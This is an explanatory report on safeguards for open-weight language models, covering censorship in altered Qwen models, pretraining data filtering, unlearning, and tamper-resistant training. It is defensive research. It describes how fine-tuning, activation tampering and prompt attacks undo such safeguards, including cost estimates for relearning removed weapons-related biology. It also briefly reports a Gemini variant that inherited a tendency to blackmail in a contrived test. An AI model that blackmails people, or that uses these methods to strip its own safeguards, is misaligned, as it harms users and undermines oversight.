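Developers have tried to remove this behaviour since at least 2024. Willison (2024) reported an informal test in which some Dolphin models, fine-tuned from Qwen 2, seemed largely free of it. In late 2026, three companies published altered Qwen models with their own measurements.

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) covers two companies that altered Qwen models. Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and tested it on 113 sensitive questions in Chinese. A judge model rated 86.7% of the original model's answers as censored, compared with 3.5% of the edited model's. Hirundo retrained Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, and reported that the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on a test Hirundo had written. Nobody outside the two companies had replicated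 either result by 1 November. A third company, Nous Research, retrained Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values". Its *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) links to the weights, the training data and the 803-prompt test the company used.

Hirundo's work also suggests that a model can have a trait that a set of political questions would not reveal. The company asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service for different clients. Standard attacks succeeded against 70% of the programs written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. After retraining, that gap was no longer significant, but in a further comparison a gap remained between the US contractor and a neutral client. Hirundo does not claim that anyone created the gap deliberately.

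The only outside check on altered models of this kind comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that some fine-tuned versions of Qwen lean less towards China, but that the original lean "can still creep out". Ozerov also found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions and often endorse official positions instead. A developer who checks only whether a model answers political questions could therefore miss a remaining lean towards China.

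### Self-description and inherited habits

There is much less evidence on self-description, such as whether a derivative still gives its parent's name or repeats what the parent was trained to say about itself. The closest result concerns habits that pass from one model to another through training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini trained on another model's example responses. This version was prone to confusion about the date and, in a contrived test, to blackmail.

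They traced both habits largely to the teacher model that wrote the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the habits, but deleting the prompts did not. Many developers fine-tune on text that another model wrote, so a derivative can pick up traits from that model as well as from its parent. If a derivative gives the wrong name or date, either model may be the cause.

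### Whether slant outlasts refusals

The evidence does not establish that political slant lasts longer than refusals, although traces of slant turn up in models that other companies have retrained. A proper test would involve measuring both traits in one model, fine-tuning it on harmless data with several seeds and measuring both again, which none of the studies above did.

Llama kept about three quarters of its refusals after role-play training, while two of the four Japanese derivatives showed no measurable avoidance of political topics. These results don't give a clear answer, because the parent models were different and the Japanese companies had done further pretraining, which usually involves much more training than one pass through a role-play dataset.

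The shallow-safety explanation doesn't clearly predict which trait would better survive fine-tuning. R1's censored replies follow a fixed form from the first word, with no reasoning before them, so they may depend on the opening tokens as much as refusals do. Slant expressed as a considered opinion could be more durable, but nobody has shown that it is.

Slant may be easier to overlook than other problems. Customers complain when a model refuses their questions, and a model that starts helping with crimes will fail a standard safety test. But a Japanese company testing a customer-service model has little reason to ask it about Taiwan. Some traits may therefore persist in derivatives because nobody looked for them, rather than because they were hard to remove.

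## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data hold up after release?

Refusal training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. With data filtering, the lab removes selected material before training, so the model never learns it. Someone who wants that knowledge from the released weights has to train the model further on suitable text, because making it more willing to answer isn't enough.

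Filtering should also hold up better against accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts may weaken its refusals, but the transcripts won't teach the model virology. But filters miss some documents, and a model may piece a subject together from related material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much ignorance remains in practice, using language models with 6.9 billion parameters.

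### The filtering pipeline

The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. To avoid handling truly hazardous information, it used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. WMDP-Bio is a public test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The training data consisted of about 410 million web documents for the main phase and 89 million documents, with a larger share of science, for a short final phase.

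The first stage was a keyword screen. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, and the team narrowed these to 6,178 terms that were rare elsewhere. Any document with fewer than two of the terms passed without further checks, which cleared about 91% of documents. The screen took very little compute because it needed only a text search.

In the second stage, a classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to be about the target subject. The classifier was a small language model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents.

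O'Brien and colleagues compared two main filters. The strong filter removed everything the screen flagged, without using the classifier, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. To keep the amount of science similar, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the screen had flagged but the classifier had cleared. They also repeated a small part of the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

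Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation used for training, even with both stages running on all the data. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

The larger drawback was that filtering also removed harmless text. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword screen caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. The team did not measure accuracy on the real training data. Samples of what the weak filter removed included papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

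### Scores before and after retraining

The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For comparison, it took the model trained on unfiltered data and added defences afterwards. The main one was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject. A second version combined circuit breaking with adversarial training.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest of the four answers. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. It also built a completion test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests in the table.

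| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the completion score down to about the level of guessing, but the multiple-choice score stayed 9 or 10 points above that level. Either some knowledge got through the filter or the models were still using clues in the answer options. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test and is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

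Circuit breaking did about as well as filtering before anyone altered the models, but filtering held up better under retraining. The team fine-tuned each model on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of scientific papers. Earlier defences added after training had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the post-training defences in the comparison.

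The researchers then repeated the procedure with ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology did not change. For ordinary developers, this may be the more important result. Filtering affects every copy of the model, and harmless fine-tuning of this kind does not undo it, so nearly all of these developers' copies should keep the protection.

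Filtering did worse against tampering with the models' internal activations while they ran. This tampering raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant.

### The cost of teaching the subject back

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to process the text and four to work out and apply the correction. The longest retraining run therefore needed about

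6 × (6.9 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that. At that rate, the run would take a little under nine hours on one processor, compared with about 15,600 processor-hours to pretrain each model.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure from the running times that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They estimated that one such run would take close to ten hours on a newer processor and cost about $50. The cost rises in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same run on a model ten times larger would require around $500 of computing power, a very small barrier for a determined group.

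O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the bottleneck may instead be good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that a comparable collection could cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert input. Actually hazardous material may be even harder to assemble, because someone has to know which documents matter and whether they are correct.

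That estimate could be too high or too low. The $200,000 also paid for test questions, which a misuser would not need. O'Brien and colleagues say the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and the capability a model gains from it is poorly understood. The barrier also differs by field. Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data for protein models is already public.

### Tests at other sizes

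In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) later tested filtering on smaller models, which they trained with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small can't show dangerous skills, so they removed medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. Their best method blanked out the medical words in a document and trained on the rest, rather than discarding the whole document.

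The effect grew with model size. With words blanked out of its training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Blanking out words also withstood retraining on 13 times as many tokens as RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, while removing documents withstood only 1.5 times as many. The tenfold margin in *Deep Ignorance* therefore does not hold for every filtering method.

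In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of it to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one reverse step made the model less likely to produce the medical text. The resulting model, with 1.03 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered one, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

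O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related idea with less success. They used another model to rewrite biology papers with false information, then mixed these papers into the final phase of training. The false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the trained model's scores on weapons-related questions, perhaps by exposing it to more of the vocabulary.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied models that read protein sequences instead of language. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and the developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already exclude data on some viruses from training. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. Performance fell on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and stayed about the same on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the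 removed data restored nearly all of the lost performance.

The table below shows how much retraining filtered models needed to match unfiltered ones. It includes a filtering test from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about another method, described at the end of this section.

| Study | Largest model | Material removed | Retraining needed after filtering alone |
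|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion (proteins) | Viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens, or $47 to $79 |

The three language-model results differ by a factor of about 3,000, and much of that difference probably comes from the tests used. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as a small unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model may still get wrong after learning a field's vocabulary. A claim that a filter withstands a certain number of tokens means little without a description of the test.

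The studies also differ on how model size affects recovery. In the protein models, the retraining needed rose steeply as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger ones. Glarou and Jaggi found that, with filtering alone, the retraining needed fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens in their smallest model to 0.10 million in their largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their pretraining. Their larger models were also trained on more text, whereas all the protein models were trained on the same amount of data, which may explain part of the difference.

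These language models are all much smaller than the strongest open-weight releases. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were also undertrained by current standards.

### Material supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use information that was missing from that data if a user pastes in a scientific paper containing it, or if the model finds such a paper with a search tool.

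O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly on the questions alone but well when also given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly either way, so the two defences complement each other. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, no combination of defences held.

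How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model gives limited extra help if a person could easily find the dangerous information by searching without it. That argument is strongest for single facts and weaker for tasks that involve finding many sources, judging which are right and combining them, because a capable model could do some of that work for someone who lacks the training. Partly for this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend against relying on filtering alone, though they call it one of the most durable defences available.

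### Knowledge, tendencies and shared skills

Filtering works less well against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues. The filtered one was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples of compliance in the prompt.

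Their explanation is that a model needs precise facts to give useful help with a technical subject, and those facts come from a small share of documents. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime, and it can learn either behaviour from a few examples. It may even need training on toxic text to recognise and avoid it.

Labs usually want a model to refuse dangerous questions as well as lack the answers. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering others. The model that had never seen medical words refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained without whole medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that the first model had learned to separate familiar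 words from unfamiliar ones. It could not reliably tell one missing subject from another, so a lab would struggle to set different refusal rules for each subject.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that filtering can provide durable safeguards when it removes a whole scientific or engineering domain, but not when it removes only narrower topics within one.

Cybersecurity material is harder to filter than biology material because harmful and useful skills overlap so much. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same analysis whether the goal is to patch it or exploit it. A filter that removed attack techniques would also remove much of what defenders study. Labs may also have commercial reasons to keep this material. Casper and colleagues list the problem as an open question, and none of the filtering experiments above tested it.

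### Filtering at the labs

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would score 25%, the team describes this as a 33% reduction:

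(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

Scores on general knowledge, science, code, maths and prose did not fall significantly. The starting score on harmful knowledge was already close to guessing, so the model had little of that knowledge to lose. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore it, which is the main question for open weights.

The study also shows that choosing a filter is hard. The team compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents, and the best was a large model that followed written instructions. But when the researchers used it to double-check documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the filtering slightly increased the trained model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A lab may discover such a problem only after it has paid for a full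 training run.

Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's later tests found its gpt-oss filter ineffective. They also say model cards often omit how much data a lab removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter works and another doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute considers data curation one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk, and also notes that the labs' methods and results are not public. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (Fortune, 2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said that large companies could "absolutely do this" but are very secretive about their training. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

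### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

A filter has to label every document correctly before training starts. Another approach is to train the model on the dangerous material but steer what it learns from that material into a small set of parameters, which the lab then deletes.

Shilov and colleagues developed one version, called selective gradient masking. In their largest experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other internal units in each layer for biology. Training then followed different rules for three groups of documents:

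- Documents labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters.
- For some of the documents labelled as safe, the team switched the reserved parameters off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- All remaining documents trained the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than ordinary filtering does. Once the reserved parameters begin to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change those parameters too. The team showed this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. With a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) left unlabelled, the finished model was as good at Spanish as one trained normally on about 1 million Spanish tokens. An ordinary filter with the same error rate would have left all 144 million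 tokens in the training data.

The method was no harder to undo than filtering. Restoring biology to the 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after a broad filter and seven times as many as after RMU. The method also made training about 5% less efficient. The researchers expect the model to be as vulnerable as a filtered one to someone supplying the removed material in the prompt.

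*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own module and switches modules on or off during training according to the text in each batch. Deleting a module held up better against malicious fine-tuning than removing the knowledge after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular sub-networks that the developer can remove.

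With any of these methods, a lab could get two models from one training run. It could publish the weights without the sensitive part and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers. The lab has to delete the sensitive part before release, because anyone who downloads the complete weights can keep that part.

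## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a finished model?

Data filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a lab that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model would have to train a new one from the start. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative, in which the lab trains or edits the finished model to remove particular knowledge. Researchers first developed it for privacy, to let a company delete one person's records from a model. For safety, labs usually need to remove a whole subject, and they may not have every document the model learned it from.

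### Forgetting one subject and keeping the rest

Unlearning has two aims, and each needs its own data. The forget set contains text on the unwanted subject, and the retain set contains text that represents everything the model should still know. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its developers want. Most unlearning methods combine two losses:

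L = L_forget + α × L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second stays low as long as the model does well on the retain set. The developer chooses α. A higher value protects general ability but usually weakens forgetting.

Gradient difference is one of the simplest methods. It applies ordinary next-word training to the retain set and the reverse to the forget set:

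L = −(prediction error on the forget set) + α × (prediction error on the retain set)

If α is zero, only the reversed training remains, which researchers call gradient ascent. Prediction error has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep increasing it until the model no longer writes fluently.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of its output. As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, its activations. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the full loss, which developers apply as follows:

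1. They pick a random direction u and a scale c, and keep both fixed.
2. They feed in text from the forget set and penalise the distance between the activations at one layer and the point c × u.
3. They feed in text from the retain set and penalise any difference from the original model's activations.
4. They adjust the weights to reduce both penalties, and repeat.

L = average of ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain) − h_original(retain)‖²

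Here h stands for the activations. After training, any text on the unwanted subject produces much the same meaningless activations, so later layers receive little usable information.

### The WMDP test

Researchers usually score these methods on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the source of the biology questions used to test data filtering. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with an early form of RMU. According to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), the public test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and the rest on chemistry.

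The questions ask about knowledge that is close to dangerous information or a step towards it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues also set aside 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts it knows.

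Their early form of RMU, called CUT, pushed activations along the difference between prompts describing the model as a novice and as an expert, rather than in a random direction. They tested it on two open-weight models, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Guessing would score 25% on each test in the table.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
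| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

General knowledge dropped only slightly overall, but the losses were larger in neighbouring subjects. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which doctors and network administrators need. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

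Researchers proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose users can send prompts but can't access the weights. A lab that publishes weights needs the unlearning to withstand further training as well as prompts.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

A low WMDP score could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. Later studies found that Li and colleagues' method left much of the knowledge in the model. Li and colleagues had thought the method did more than hide the knowledge, because simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely recover the answers.

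Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, nobody could work out the answer from the weights, however they examined them. In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

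where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other.

Nobody can directly measure how much knowledge remains in a large model after unlearning, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test. They took facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn them all. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If it got the remaining facts right, it must still have held them, because the retraining data did not contain them.

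They used Llama 3 8B and compared it with a copy that had skipped unlearning but had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining

The rate was at least 88% for RMU, gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. A model that knew nothing would still score above zero on this measure, because it could guess a quarter of the answers correctly, but 88% is far above what guessing would give. Most of the knowledge also came back after unlearning strong enough to seriously damage the model's other abilities.

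The result was different for facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning, which were the birthdays of invented people. The recovery rate for these facts was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on incorrect answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Many unlearning studies use invented facts like these, so they may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

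### How quickly the knowledge comes back

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. They then tried to restore its WMDP biology score with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering with the weights or activations. The table gives results for four of the methods, with fluency in conversation scored out of 1.

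| Method | Score after unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM (a method that erases a concept) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |

Unlearning held up fairly well against these prompts but badly against tampering. After tampering, the RMU model's score regained about 70% of what it had lost ((57 − 26) / (70 − 26) = 0.70), and some other methods lost nearly all their effect. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning undid state-of-the-art unlearning, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted for up to 10,000 steps. The only method that kept the score below 57% simulates tampering during training, an approach covered in the next section,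 but it left the model barely fluent.

Retraining can restore removed knowledge even when the training text doesn't contain the missing facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained an RMU model on ten examples from outside the forget set. Its biology score rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%. A copy with refusal training on the same subjects rose to 57.0%, so unlearning offered no more protection than refusals did. They also found a prompt attack that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9%, which suggests that it resists prompts less well than Che and colleagues' tests indicated.

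Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a harmless example in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They trained Llama 2 7B on Harry Potter material, made it unlearn that material, and retrained it on excerpts that did not mention Hermione Granger. After light unlearning, the retrained model supplied her name more than 70% of the time, but recovery became harder as the unlearning went further. Retraining on general, publicly available articles had a similar effect on models that had unlearned the WMDP subjects.

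Hu and colleagues attribute this to the new text sharing subject matter with the forgotten text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that shared subject matter plays only a limited part and that similar sentence structure matters more. In that study, varying the sentence structure of the forget set made forgetting faster and more durable.

The kind of text used for retraining also affects how quickly an unlearned model recovers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared retraining on equal amounts of the forgotten text, related text and unrelated text. All three worked, but the forgotten text restored a model fastest. In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model had unlearned a set of research abstracts and computer code. After retraining with a single pass through that material, its accuracy on it returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% originally.

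Xu and colleagues sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether the model's general ability collapses and whether retraining restores what it lost. They often found that the model lost only the targeted knowledge and that retraining restored it. In other cases the model's general ability collapsed, sometimes permanently. They rarely saw a permanent loss of only the targeted knowledge, and they describe their one example as only "seemingly irreversible".

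Ordinary developers could therefore undo unlearning accidentally. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which compressing a model brought unlearned knowledge back. Since many people download compressed copies, a lab would need to test those as well as its own files. Anyone who downloads an altered copy also gets the recovered knowledge, though an accidental recovery does little harm if nobody asks the model about weapons.

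### Why retraining works so well

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) traces the problem to where unlearning methods change the model. The researchers broke down the model's activity on the forget set into directions and ranked them by how much the activity varied along each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top directions for WMDP biology represented common English words and broad terms such as "virus", while the lower ones represented specialised laboratory topics.

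Existing methods made 33% to 41% of their measured changes in the top 50 directions, and fine-tuning to restore the knowledge made 34% of its changes there. This would explain both common failures of unlearning, because changes in shared directions damage harmless abilities, and later training on almost any similar text tends to reverse them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a similar explanation and proposes a version of RMU that avoids the main directions.

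RepSelect also avoids them. It works out which weight changes would make the model forget, shrinks the part of those changes that lies in the top directions, and applies what remains in a single update. This took 5 to 20 minutes per model. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models, the largest with 15.7 billion parameters, and five kinds of content. After retraining, the remaining drop in the model's probability of giving the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best of five older methods. General knowledge scores stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

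Those ratios need careful interpretation. Every method had to stop once it had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. Under that limit, the older methods had removed little of Llama's biology knowledge even before retraining, so RepSelect was compared with weak results. The retraining was also light, with ten passes through 282 short texts for biology, compared with up to 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. RepSelect may be the best of the quick methods, but its results don't show that it is as durable as filtering. Casper and colleagues point out that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, while outside testers have broken them within several hundred steps at most.

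Researchers are also still working on the original problem of lowering test scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) describes a method that lowers scores on WMDP biology and cybersecurity more than RMU does and keeps slightly more general knowledge. RMU's scores were already low before anyone retrained the model, so for open weights a further drop matters less than whether scores stay low after retraining.

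### Training a new copy on the unlearned model's output

If an unlearned model's weights still hold the knowledge, a lab could train a new model to copy its behaviour and discard the old weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed how much knowledge a model can retain even when its output no longer reveals it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same output, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one.

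In distillation of this kind, the copy learns only what the first model displays, so knowledge that the first model hides mostly stays behind. Building a completely new copy costs a great deal, and Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO:

1. They apply an ordinary unlearning method to the model.
2. They damage a copy of the unlearned model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
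3. They train the damaged copy on the unlearned model's output until it regains most of its ability.

The formula for the damage is

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × noise.

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. (This α is separate from the one in the unlearning loss.) At α = 0 nothing changes, and when both are 1 the copy starts from scratch. More damage made the forgotten ability harder to restore but required more training to repair. With Korean, an α of 0.2 was enough to help noticeably. When the researchers made a model forget multiplication and division, they needed at least 0.55.

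At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking every document. If the same proportions held for gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, UNDO would need roughly 1.3 to 1.7 million. That is a lot of computing for a safeguard alone, but labs often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, and for those releases the only extra work would be unlearning the large model first.

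The results were weaker on Gemma 2 2B, a realistic model. UNDO made WMDP knowledge harder to restore, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the damaged copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Gemma's original pretraining. A lab could train on far more data, but until someone tests this, the strong results apply only to small models and simple subjects.

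### Teaching the model false information

Some researchers propose replacing dangerous knowledge with errors. A model that had learned a wrong version of a dangerous procedure could comply with a request for it without helping the person asking. Developers can implant such an error by editing particular parameters or by fine-tuning the model on text that presents it as true.

Casper and colleagues list several problems with both approaches. The false belief may not carry over when someone asks the question differently. It can also interfere with other changes to the model and affect related facts, because a model that has learned one falsehood about a chemical or a virus may infer others from it. The method has also been hard to scale up, as O'Brien and colleagues found when their false biology papers often raised scores on weapons-related questions.

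There is some evidence that a model trained on incorrect answers still retains the true ones. Deeb and Roger tested this method alongside two others. It lowered accuracy the least, and retraining then restored that accuracy. However, they taught the model several conflicting wrong answers to each question, and one consistent false account might last longer.

False answers would also be harder for honest users to notice than refusals. A student can respond to a refusal by looking elsewhere but may rely on a confident error. With open weights, the error could spread to derivative models whose makers know nothing about it.

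### Unlearned models that people can download

The unlearned models available for download are mostly research copies. Li and colleagues published theirs, and the RMU version of Zephyr became a standard target for later tests. Che and colleagues released 64 more, covering eight methods at different strengths. These studies include no example of a major lab using unlearning on an open-weight model before release, though labs could have done so without announcing it.

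## Can a model be trained to resist tampering?

Refusal training and most unlearning methods aren't designed to withstand later changes to the weights, and further training often undoes their effects. Some researchers have therefore made tampering part of the training itself. They simulate an alteration, check whether the safeguard still works, and adjust the original model so that the safeguard holds up better next time. Henderson and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for an older type of language model, and later teams extended the idea to chatbots.

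### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training, and repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as a misuser might. This is the inner loop.
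2. Measure how well the safeguard works in the altered copy, and calculate which change to the copy's weights would improve it.
3. Apply that change to the original model, along with a second change that protects its general ability. This is the outer update.

The whole procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the altered model still behaves safely. L_retain is low when the unaltered model predicts ordinary text well and its activations stay close to what they were before this training. The developer chooses λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the two aims.

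As a shortcut in step 3, TAR applies the altered copy's correction directly to the original, because calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would affect a 64-step training run would take too much computation.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction error large, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell back. Rewarding the altered copy for being uncertain, with its probability spread over many possible next words, worked better and hindered the attacker through all 64 steps.

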